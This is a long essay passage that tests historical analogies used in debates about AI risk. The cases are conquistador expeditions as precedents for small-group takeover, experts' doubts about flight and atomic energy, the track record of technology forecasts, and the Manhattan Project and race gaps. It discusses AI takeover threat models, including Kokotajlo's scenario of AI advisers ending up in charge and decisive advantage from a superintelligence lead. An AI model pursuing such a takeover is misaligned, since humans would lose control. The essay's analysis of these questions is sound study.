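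Hernando de Soto's failure is the hardest to explain by inexperience. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa and had gone home rich. In 1539 he landed in Florida with some 200 horses and more than 600 men, over three times as many men as Pizarro had taken to Peru. For four years they marched from one chiefdom to the next, fighting and seizing food. They found no gold and established no colony. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico.

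Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés, invaded Yucatán in 1527 and again in 1531, and the Maya drove him out both times. His son founded a lasting capital at Mérida in 1542, but the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Diego de Almagro, who had been Pizarro's partner, set off for Chile in 1535 with about 500 Spaniards and thousands of Andean auxiliaries, many of whom froze to death in the mountains. He found nothing comparable to Peru and turned back.

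Most of these expeditions entered territory with no emperor to take hostage and no capital whose fall would settle the war. A reader of *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a later post by Kokotajlo, made this point about the Maya, whose political fragmentation made them more resilient. The reader also urged Kokotajlo to study places where Europeans had failed as well as places where they had succeeded, and mentioned Japan and China.

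Albuquerque also had failures around the Indian Ocean. In January 1510 he and Fernando Coutinho, the marshal of Portugal, attacked Calicut, a major pepper port in south-west India. Their men looted the ruler's palace, and the defenders killed many of them as they retreated. Coutinho died and Albuquerque was badly hurt. In 1513 Albuquerque tried to storm Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, but gave up after his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his soldiers.

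Kokotajlo wrote that by 1513 Albuquerque had completed his plan to hold the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade and shut everyone else out of it. Without Aden, the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, and large quantities of spices later flowed through it to Egypt again. Farther east, a Chinese fleet expelled the Portuguese from Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong, in 1521. They got a lasting base in China only in the 1550s, at Macau, where they paid rent to Chinese officials.

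Albuquerque's record is still impressive. As governor, he took three of the five major ports he attacked (Goa, Malacca and Hormuz) and lost at Calicut and Aden. But capturing a port was a much more modest kind of conquest than Pizarro's.

### Why Cortés is the one people remember

The failed expeditions are easy to find in the archives. Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, one of the four survivors of Narváez's expedition, published a famous book about his ordeal. The bias arises because writers who want a precedent for takeover tend to select on the outcome, choosing men who succeeded.

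The winners also promoted themselves. The historian Matthew Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, traced the legend of Cortés back to Cortés himself. In his letters to the king, printed from 1522 on, Cortés presented the war as his own achievement. His chaplain and secretary, Francisco López de Gómara, turned the letters into a worshipful history in 1552. By the end of the century it had gone through ten Italian editions, nine French and two English. Gómara made Pizarro look illiterate and greedy by comparison, and his criticism of the conquest of Peru led Spain to ban the book.

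Later writers compared Cortés to Julius Caesar, Alexander the Great and Moses. Restall argues that even hostile biographers have mostly preserved the legend, because a villain who conquers Mexico single-handed is as exceptional as a hero who does. A modern reader who picks Cortés as a case study is choosing from a set of famous examples that Cortés himself helped to shape.

### How the rate depends on the rule

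The Spanish crown's contracts with its captains are close to a sampling frame for expeditions. A captain who wanted to explore, conquer or settle new land needed a *capitulación*, which set out his powers and his share of the profits. *El sistema de capitulaciones en el descubrimiento y conquista del Nuevo Mundo* (Diego Fernández Sotelo, 1989) explains that the captain paid for everything and the treasury risked nothing. He usually had to borrow, often from Genoese or German bankers, so the licence requirement also screened out people whom nobody would back. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who had once held a licence himself, complained that some captains financed each conquest with what they had stolen in the previous one.

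del Vas Mingo (1985), in *Las Ordenanzas de 1573, sus antecedentes y consecuencias*, lists 42 of these contracts with their dates, and she later published the texts of 75. The crown issued them before anyone knew how the expeditions would end.

One possible rule is to take every contract from 1518 to 1534 that, by her account, made its holder an *adelantado*, or frontier governor, somewhere on the American mainland. Eight qualify:

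- Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, received the right to conquer Yucatán and the nearby coast in 1518. He sent Cortés ahead, and Cortés disobeyed him and kept Mexico for himself.
- Rodrigo de Bastidas (1524) founded Santa Marta, in modern Colombia. His own men stabbed him, but the town survived.
- Montejo (1526) needed three campaigns to conquer part of Yucatán.
- Narváez (1526) died with almost all his men.
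- The Welsers (1528), a German banking family, spent years hunting for gold in Venezuela, and the crown eventually took the colony back.
- Pizarro (1529) conquered the Incas.
- Pedro de Mendoza (1534) founded Buenos Aires, which the settlers abandoned in 1541, and died on the way home. Some of his men founded Asunción, which lasted.
- Almagro (1534) turned back from Chile.

The success rate among these eight can be almost anything, depending on what counts as success:

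| What counts as success | Contracts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The holder conquered an empire | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| The holder or someone he sent out conquered an empire | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| The expedition or a later one under the same contract founded a lasting colony | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Spain had a lasting settlement somewhere in the territory by 1565 | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The only difference between the first two rows is Cortés. He had no royal licence to conquer Mexico, and del Vas Mingo lists him only in 1529, when he got a contract to explore the Pacific. A strict rule therefore excludes the most famous success, along with some failures. Córdoba drops out because he sailed with permission from Cuba, not from the king, Ayllón because she does not record the title of *adelantado* for him, and De Soto because his contract dates from 1537. With only eight cases, one change moves the rate by more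 than twelve percentage points.

The third row depends on how one treats the Welsers. They handed back a colony with some surviving towns, so a generous judge could count them as a sixth success. It also matters whether one counts contracts or invasions. Pizarro made two voyages down the Pacific coast before the one that brought him to Atahualpa, and Montejo's men invaded Yucatán three times, so counting invasions would lower the rate for both.

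Kokotajlo could fairly object that most of these men never attacked an empire. If the reference class is "Spanish invasions of American states with millions of subjects", it has two members and a success rate of 100%, but those are the same two cases that prompted the argument. This class also leaves out de Soto and Almagro, who were looking for another Peru and would have counted if they had found one.

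The last row concerns a different question from the others. A captain deciding whether to invest his fortune needed to know how often a single expedition paid off, but people living in Florida needed to know whether the Spaniards would ever settle there. Failed expeditions did not rule that out. Narváez and de Soto were ruined, but the crown had lost no money and could license somebody else. Pedro Menéndez de Avilés founded St Augustine in 1565. If each attempt had a one-in-eight chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be about 49%.

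### Five hundred men and their allies

The figure of 500 men is accurate for Cortés's landing, but it leaves out the allies who fought beside the Spaniards in the war. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (first published in 2003) challenged the belief that a handful of Spanish adventurers had defeated whole empires. Dyck (2024) reviews an updated edition alongside seven other recent books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. He writes that historians have spent most of five centuries asking how a small group of Spaniards beat huge armies, and he calls this question misleading. Many of the conquerors were Indigenous people pursuing their own aims, and others were Black Africans. In Mexico, local leaders often sought out the Spaniards as allies. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the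 climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

The figures in Kokotajlo's own summary support this. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, he gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking army, which was between a quarter and two and a half times the size of the defending force, depending on which estimates are right. In Peru, Andean allies helped save the Spaniards when an Inca army besieged them in Cuzco in 1536.

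The conquest was also unfinished when the capital fell. Dyck notes that Restall counts the idea of a quick and complete conquest among his seven myths. For years afterwards, the Spaniards ruled through local nobles and collected tribute much as the old empires had. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a reader argued to Kokotajlo that talk of "conquest" repeats the conquerors' own propaganda. He answered that the comparison does not require complete control, only a point after which the losers can no longer throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive.

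Alliances also explain much of the Portuguese record. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that new weapons and tactics had little to do with European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. In his account, Europeans did well where they found local support, and above all where they deferred to powerful states instead of fighting them. The Portuguese paid rent for Macau, which fits this account better than one of irresistible conquest.

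None of this refutes Kokotajlo, who had stressed diplomacy from the start and called local allies crucial to Albuquerque's success. But it means that his examples show a few hundred outsiders joining a large coalition against an empire of millions and ending up in control, not defeating the empire by themselves.

### The dispute over smallpox

Matthew Barnett, summarising the essay for an AI alignment newsletter, thought Kokotajlo had overlooked the main cause, which was disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and then his heir, and two of his other sons fought a civil war over the succession. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived. By one estimate, smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years.

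Barnett supported this by comparing Africa with the Americas. Many African societies had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs or Incas, but they had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. If disease was decisive, he argued, people worried about AI should study engineered pandemics rather than Cortés's cunning.

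Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also thought the African case might support his argument, because if malaria and other illnesses kept Europeans out, Africa is not an example of superior weapons and cunning failing on their own.

His main reply was that even after an epidemic, the defenders remain far stronger on paper. If a small force can take over a region with 10,000 times as many people, and disease has killed 90% of them, the survivors still outnumber the force 1,000 to one. The lesson would then apply only "in times of chaos and disruption", but such times are common enough.

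Barnett answered that losing nine people in ten does more to a society than shrink it. Its chain of command collapses, its survivors are nursing the sick, and nobody brings in the harvest. He could imagine an Inca fleet capturing Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had just died. He also complained that the weakened conclusion was close to trivial, since nobody doubts that organised groups can take over places in complete disarray.

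Another reader traced their disagreement to how much power a society loses when 90% of its people die. Kokotajlo assumed it loses about 90%, while Barnett thought the loss was more like 99.9%. On Barnett's figure, an advantage of 10,000 to 1 shrinks to 10 to 1, which makes the conquest less surprising. Both men more or less accepted this summary. But neither had measured the loss, and the comparison of headcounts leaves out the allies who did most of the fighting on Cortés's side.

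The timing of the epidemics makes disease a better explanation for Peru than for Mexico. Cortés had already entered Tenochtitlan, seized the emperor Moctezuma and ruled through him for months before smallpox arrived in 1520, apparently with the expedition Narváez led to arrest Cortés. Smallpox then struck Cortés's allies in Tlaxcala as well as his enemies. In Peru the epidemic set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo suspected that disease mattered most later, when the Spaniards betrayed their allies and settlers took over land that too few people were left to defend.

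He at first accepted part of the criticism and added the caveat about chaos and disruption to his essay. Then, before starting a 1,400-page history by William Prescott, he listed his predictions, with probabilities, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He gave an 80% chance that he would conclude Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without the disease. After reading the book, he scored this prediction as correct and put Cortés's chance at possibly more than half. He had also given a 60% chance to finding evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards, but he found little or none. After reading further histories, he withdrew the caveat.

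Recording predictions before reading a book is much better than deciding afterward that one was right, but Kokotajlo judged his own predictions, and a reader pointed out that his criteria were vague. Prescott was also a poor source to test them against. He wrote in the 1840s, and Dyck describes him as a founder of the tradition that credits brave and resourceful Europeans and gives everyone else a minor role. Charles Mann's *1493*, which Kokotajlo also read, gives smallpox a larger role in the fall of Tenochtitlan, but Kokotajlo decided that Mann had exaggerated. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence about his own confidence than about the historical question.

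### What survives of the possibility claim

Barnett objected to the claim that modest advantages are often enough by themselves for a small group to take over a large region. He did not dispute the weaker claim that small groups with modest advantages can sometimes do so. The failed expeditions support his objection, but they don't refute the weaker claim, since Cortés and Pizarro did end up ruling millions of people.

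Some of the handicaps on Kokotajlo's list are better supported than others. The conquistadors did quarrel among themselves. Cortés fought the army that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's faction went to war with Almagro and executed him while the Incas were still resisting. The invaders also began with a tiny share of the region's resources, but they had more by the time they won. Kokotajlo was answering people who accepted that a newcomer might take over if its power grew much faster than everyone else's, but who thought this would require a sudden explosion of machine intelligence in one place. Cortés's force grew from 500 men to perhaps 100,000 in two years, mostly through alliances.

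The claim about ignorance needs more qualification. Cortés and Pizarro knew too little about their targets, but they still had more useful experience than the people they attacked. Córdoba's disastrous voyage had brought back gold and a captive Maya who later served Cortés as an interpreter. Kokotajlo found in his reading that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru. The Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

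Historians dispute the claim about technology most. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues that Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military equipment, though often not in other technologies. He thinks any one of steel, horses or disciplined formations could have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage, and that Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If he is right, we can learn little from the conquests about an AI whose technology is only slightly better than its rivals'. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but doubted that it was enough without the experience to use it. De Soto failed despite having steel, horses and experience.

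He lacked a large and lasting coalition of local people who wanted to bring down a common enemy. Kokotajlo imagined an AI takeover along similar lines, as a war between two groups of humans in which the side with AI advisers wins and then finds that the advisers are in charge.

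## Powered flight and the atomic bomb, and the inventions that did not arrive

According to a popular story, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. People cite stories like this to argue that experts often doubt a technology shortly before it appears, so experts' doubts about AI should not reassure anyone.

Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people can. Some researchers thought that work on its safety could wait until AGI was closer. Yudkowsky replied that no event would make it obvious that the time had come. He argued that a few years before a technology arrives, even the people who will build it often think it is decades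 away. Its arrival depends on what the leading team knows, and most experts know less than that. They also judge how hard a problem is by their current tools, which will soon improve.

He did not claim that "fifty years" usually means two. People had also called flight decades away when it really was, and he thought an inventor who can't see how to build something feels the same in both cases. This is a claim about two rates: how often experts deny inventions that are about to arrive, and how often they deny inventions that are not. Suppose that an invention has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose also that experts deny 60% of the inventions that arrive in that time and 90% of those that don't. After a denial, the chance is

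$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 14\%$$

If experts denied both kinds equally often, it would stay at 20%. These figures are invented, and the essay's examples can't provide real ones because they all concern inventions that arrived.

### What Wright, Rutherford and Fermi said

The fifty-year figure comes from Wilbur Wright, but *Great Aviation Quotes*, an online collection, traces it to a November 1908 speech in Paris, where he was accepting a gold medal and joking about his failings as a prophet. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a page about the brothers' 1901 glider tests, quotes a written version in which he predicted that men would fly one day, but not in his and Orville's lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and TIME magazine has repeated that as a prediction from 1901.

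In all three versions, Wilbur lost heart that summer, when the new glider produced far less lift than he had calculated. He sounded more hopeful within weeks. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago that September, he treated balance and steering as the one great problem still to solve (Wright, 1901). The famous remark is better evidence of his mood after a bad season than of his considered opinion.

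Flight had many sincere doubters. Orville Wright recalled that people generally considered it impossible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. Even Octave Chanute, an engineer, flight enthusiast and friend of the Wrights, wrote in Popular Science Monthly (1904), a few months after the first flights, that flying machines would be useful for sport but not as commercial carriers.

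Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, made his "moonshine" remark at a British Association meeting in September 1933, but reports of his words differ. According to a summary in *Nature*, he warned that hopes of getting power from changing one element into another were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom*, a cable in the Otago Daily Times (1933), is similarly sweeping. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a press version in which he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge.

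The narrower version of Rutherford's remark was correct. Almost all the protons that physicists fired at atoms missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Yudkowsky wrote that Rutherford was dismissing energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Rutherford said on another occasion that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. But by 1936 he thought that slow neutrons opened "new possibilities" if someone could produce them using little energy.

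Rutherford's remark is famous partly because of the physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in a newspaper. While crossing a London street, Szilard realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the process might sustain itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells the story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and concludes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

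*Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) describes a much slower process. Szilard had no idea which element would sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, misled by a published error in the mass of helium. He then wanted £2,000 to test every element in turn, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann could not raise the money. On 21 December 1938, after experiments on indium had also failed, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal as soon as he understood their result.

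Russell's version therefore leaves out five years of work and someone else's discovery. But the withdrawal is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than any of the quotations he used, because it is a dated letter from someone who had spent longer thinking about chain reactions than anyone else.

Yudkowsky also wrote that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi built the first working reactor three years later. The figure comes from Szilard, who taped his memories about twenty years after the event. Early in 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might make bombs possible and that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi asked why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and then explained that he meant 10%.

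Fermi's 10% was a first estimate, made within weeks of the news about fission and before anyone had done the crucial experiment. He had already raised the possibility at a meeting in Washington. By March he and Szilard had both detected the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. As with the superforecasters' 20% for AlphaGo, the outcome does not show that the estimate was unreasonable. Yudkowsky, who admitted he had lost the source, recalled that Fermi said a year later that useful nuclear power was fifty years off.

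The story has changed further in retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, dates the conversation to when Hitler was Germany's "new chancellor", which would be 1933. It also says that Fermi lost the argument over secrecy. In Szilard's account, Fermi wanted to publish and got his way because a French team had already published. American physicists started withholding their results in 1940.

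Badash and colleagues collected a fairer sample of expert opinion, covering what scientists said about atomic energy during the four decades before the discovery of fission, and found prominent people on both sides. The chemist Francis Aston thought in 1922 that releasing it might become humanity's greatest achievement. The mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky said its release was inevitable but might take a century. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in 1935. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr doubted that anyone would harness atomic energy. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected success, but only after people had travelled to the Moon.

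The optimists knew no more than the sceptics about how atomic energy would be released. They mostly expected improvements in known methods, and hardly anyone foresaw fission. Some of their other hopes, such as bicycle lamps lit by radium, were never realised. A forecaster in 1933 could have quoted an eminent scientist for either conclusion, but later writers quote Rutherford, a sceptic, because he makes the better story.

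### The competitors who lost

An inventor's doubts become famous only if the inventor later succeeds. Many people tried to fly before 1903, and most of them must have despaired at some point, but nobody had a reason to repeat the remarks of those who failed. If almost every inventor has periods of despair, the eventual winner will have had them too, so Wilbur Wright's pessimism is weak evidence of how close the field was to success.

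Several of his competitors seemed more likely to win. The French engineer Clément Ader got a steam-powered machine off the ground in 1890 for a hop of about 50 metres. France's war ministry paid for a successor, which failed its trials in 1897. Hiram Maxim, who had invented a machine gun, spent around £20,000 on a steam-driven biplane that weighed more than three tonnes. In 1894 it lifted off its track, broke a guard rail and crashed. Otto Lilienthal, the best glider pilot of the time, died after a crash in 1896.

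Samuel Langley had the strongest credentials of anyone attempting powered flight. He ran the Smithsonian Institution, and his unmanned steam-powered models had flown more than a kilometre. The US War Department gave him $50,000, but his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December. The Wrights, who had spent about $1,000, flew nine days later.

An observer in 1900 who saw that gliders, engines and models were all improving could reasonably have expected powered flight within a decade or two. Predicting that the Wrights would achieve it would have been far harder. Anyone who now cites them to show that two outsiders can beat a well-funded laboratory has chosen them because they succeeded. The other amateurs of the period belong in the same reference class, and nearly all of them failed.

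Fewer groups tried to build an atomic bomb than a powered aircraft, and their efforts are better documented. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb's history something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. In September 1939, Germany would have been a sensible favourite to succeed first. Its chemists had discovered fission, it had captured uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and it was the only power with a military office working solely on fission.

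Meanwhile, a poorly funded committee ran the American effort for years. Britain sent a report explaining how a bomb could work, and the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. After the government committed to the project, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as in the previous three.

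The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Japan had about 100 researchers but struggled to find uranium. The Soviet Union set its programme aside when Germany invaded and restarted it in 1943 with about 20 scientists. Britain merged its work into the American project.

One of the five programmes therefore produced a bomb before the war ended. The Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs by 1952, so extending the deadline by seven years raises the success rate from 20% to 60%. Germany and Japan had lost the war, and nobody can know whether they would have succeeded with more time.

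### Inventions that experts expected or dismissed

Flight and atomic energy fill only one of four possible combinations. Each of the others has well-known members:

| | Arrived | Had not arrived by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent experts dismissed it | Powered flight, atomic energy, space travel | Cold fusion, perpetual motion, molecular assemblers |
| Prominent experts expected it | Crewed Moon landing, ever denser computer chips | Commercial fusion power, nuclear-powered aircraft, molecular assemblers |

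Physicists have expected fusion power for seventy years. Fusion joins light atoms, as the Sun does. In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, but far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. No fusion plant sells electricity yet.

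Nuclear-powered aircraft had more official support than the Wright brothers did. In 1948 a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that the United States could build one in about 15 years for over a billion dollars. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after it had run for 15 years and spent about a billion dollars, because a militarily useful aircraft still looked remote. A bomber had carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor never powered the plane.

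Molecular assemblers appear twice in the table because experts disagreed about them. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects by putting molecules together one at a time, and that might be able to copy themselves. In a 1995 survey by *Wired* magazine, he predicted the first one for 2015. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. None had been built by 2015, but that does not prove they are impossible.

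Cold fusion is a case in which experts dismissed a claimed invention and were apparently right. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Their university said in a press release that it expected the discovery to be relatively easy to turn into a source of heat and power. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result reliably, and by November a panel for the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence. Few people cite this case as an example of sceptics' good judgement, and fewer still cite the French Academy of Sciences' decision in 1775 to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines.

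The right-hand column is provisional, because a table drawn up in 1901 would have put powered flight there. Anyone could also pad that column with hopeless ideas, so the number of entries in each cell doesn't measure how reliable experts are. The table shows only that confident experts have been both right and wrong about each kind of invention. Estimating how often they are right requires a list of predictions compiled before the outcomes were known.

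### How often technology forecasts come true

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, asked a panel to score the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half were right in each of the other fields.

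In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, organised volunteers to score the predictions for 2009 and 2019 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999.

| Forecaster | Predictions scored | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | 100 | Under 50% |
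| Asimov | 52 | 44% |
| Clarke | 277 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 60 | 32% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 172 | About 42% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 105 | About 24% |

The figures for the three novelists leave out predictions that were too ambiguous to score. Scoring predictions depends heavily on judgement. Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 and put his success rate at 86%, about twice what the volunteers found.

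Technology forecasters do not seem to err consistently in one direction on timing. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods such as extending a trend did best at predicting when.

These results suggest that a confident prediction of a new technology by a given date comes true somewhat less than half the time, and they offer some support for trusting forecasts about computing more than others. But they all concern things that somebody expected to happen, so they don't measure how often predictions that a technology won't arrive turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky's argument depends on that rate. Hardly anyone publishes long lists of inventions that will not arrive, as futurists do for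 the inventions they expect.

### Forecasts about AI that have come due

At a conference where several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and said AI would not reach 80% or 90% accuracy on them.

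Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had little basis for its confidence. By the time he wrote his essay, a new result had already reached about 70%, but the best systems were still near that level when the two years ran out around the start of 2019. They passed 90% that summer, so the panellist was right by only a few months.

Later skeptical forecasts have been less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

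Some optimistic predictions have failed just as clearly. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In July 2025 he said Tesla's driverless taxis would probably be available to half of Americans by the end of the year, but they were running in only a couple of areas. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. By the autumn he could say something close to this about many teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of the software industry in general, either then or in March 2026.

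A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues is a better test because it covered 32 milestones fixed in advance. The typical respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 34 years. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best human had scored 90. The researchers surveyed also expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker within about six years and to build any Lego set from the instructions within about eight, but no robot could do either by those dates.

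These three milestones were chosen to show errors in both directions, so they do not indicate the survey's overall accuracy. Yudkowsky also distrusted the survey because its forecasts depended on the wording of the question. Some respondents gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked almost the same question about every *occupation*, gave 121 years. This 77-year difference makes the forecast weak evidence for either a fast or a slow takeoff.

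Skeptics were most wrong about well-defined tests that a laboratory could pass on its own computers, while most of the failed promises required companies to deploy AI widely or robots to handle objects. This pattern fits the view that AI's abilities can advance much faster than its use. But it emerged only after the results were known, so testing it would require a new set of forecasts.

### The Manhattan Project as a plan

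Some people also cite the atomic bomb to argue that a government could develop AI quickly and gain a commanding lead. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, went from a neglected committee to a working weapon in about three years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

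Money was clearly important. Bohr said in April 1939 that making a bomb would "take the entire efforts of a country", and he meant that it would not happen. At its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. That scale let its managers try several methods at once without knowing which would work. They pursued both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, and according to Ord they finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other. They also backed several ways of separating uranium, but dropped the centrifuge, which small teams later made the most efficient method.

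People remember the Manhattan Project more than other crash programmes because it worked. The nuclear-powered aircraft had the same government and many of the same experts behind it, but was never built. In 1980 Congress set up a corporation to make synthetic fuel, with a target equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987, and closed it in the mid-1980s with production far below that. Campaigners for the "war on cancer" of 1971 hoped for a cure by 1976. The Apollo programme did put people on the Moon on schedule. Money seems to help most once scientists know roughly what to build, as they did for the bomb by 1942. Part of the disagreement about AI takeoff is whether AI has reached that point.

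The project was also a poor example of a close race. Its scientists feared that Germany was ahead, but before most of the American money was spent, Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war. The Americans then underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets, who had spies inside the American project, tested one in August 1949.

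The American lead in atomic weapons lasted four years. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), Katzke and Futerman accept that the bomb gave the United States unmatched influence, but stress the arms race that followed. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to stop the leader by force. Aschenbrenner could reply that falling behind an authoritarian state would be worse. The history of the bomb cannot settle this, since nobody knows what would have happened if another country had built it first.

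The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at more than one race in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted to know how far ahead the leading AI project was likely to be, because a project with a large enough lead might gain control of the world before anyone caught up. He listed six military and space technologies with the year in which each country acquired them. The first two countries in each race were:

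| Technology | First | Second | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
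| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

The average gap is two years and the median is one. But every race on the list had both a winner and a runner-up. The list omits the race to land people on the Moon, which the United States won in 1969 and no other country has completed since. Adding it leaves the median at one year, but the average no longer has a definite value, because the seventh gap is at least 57 years and still growing. The list also excludes races that nobody finished, such as the one to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on one, and in 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying theirs.

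The six gaps are not independent either, because the same two governments came first and second every time, during a rivalry in which each spied on the other and spent heavily to keep up. The gaps between companies competing to build AI might be much smaller, since their staff change jobs and they can study each other's products, or larger if one company found something important and kept it secret.

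Even with a reliable figure for the gap, answering Bostrom's question would require an estimate of how long takeoff will last. A one-year lead could be decisive if AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman in a few weeks. If that took ten years, the runner-up would stay only a little way behind.

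## The Industrial Revolution, and the growth spurts that ended

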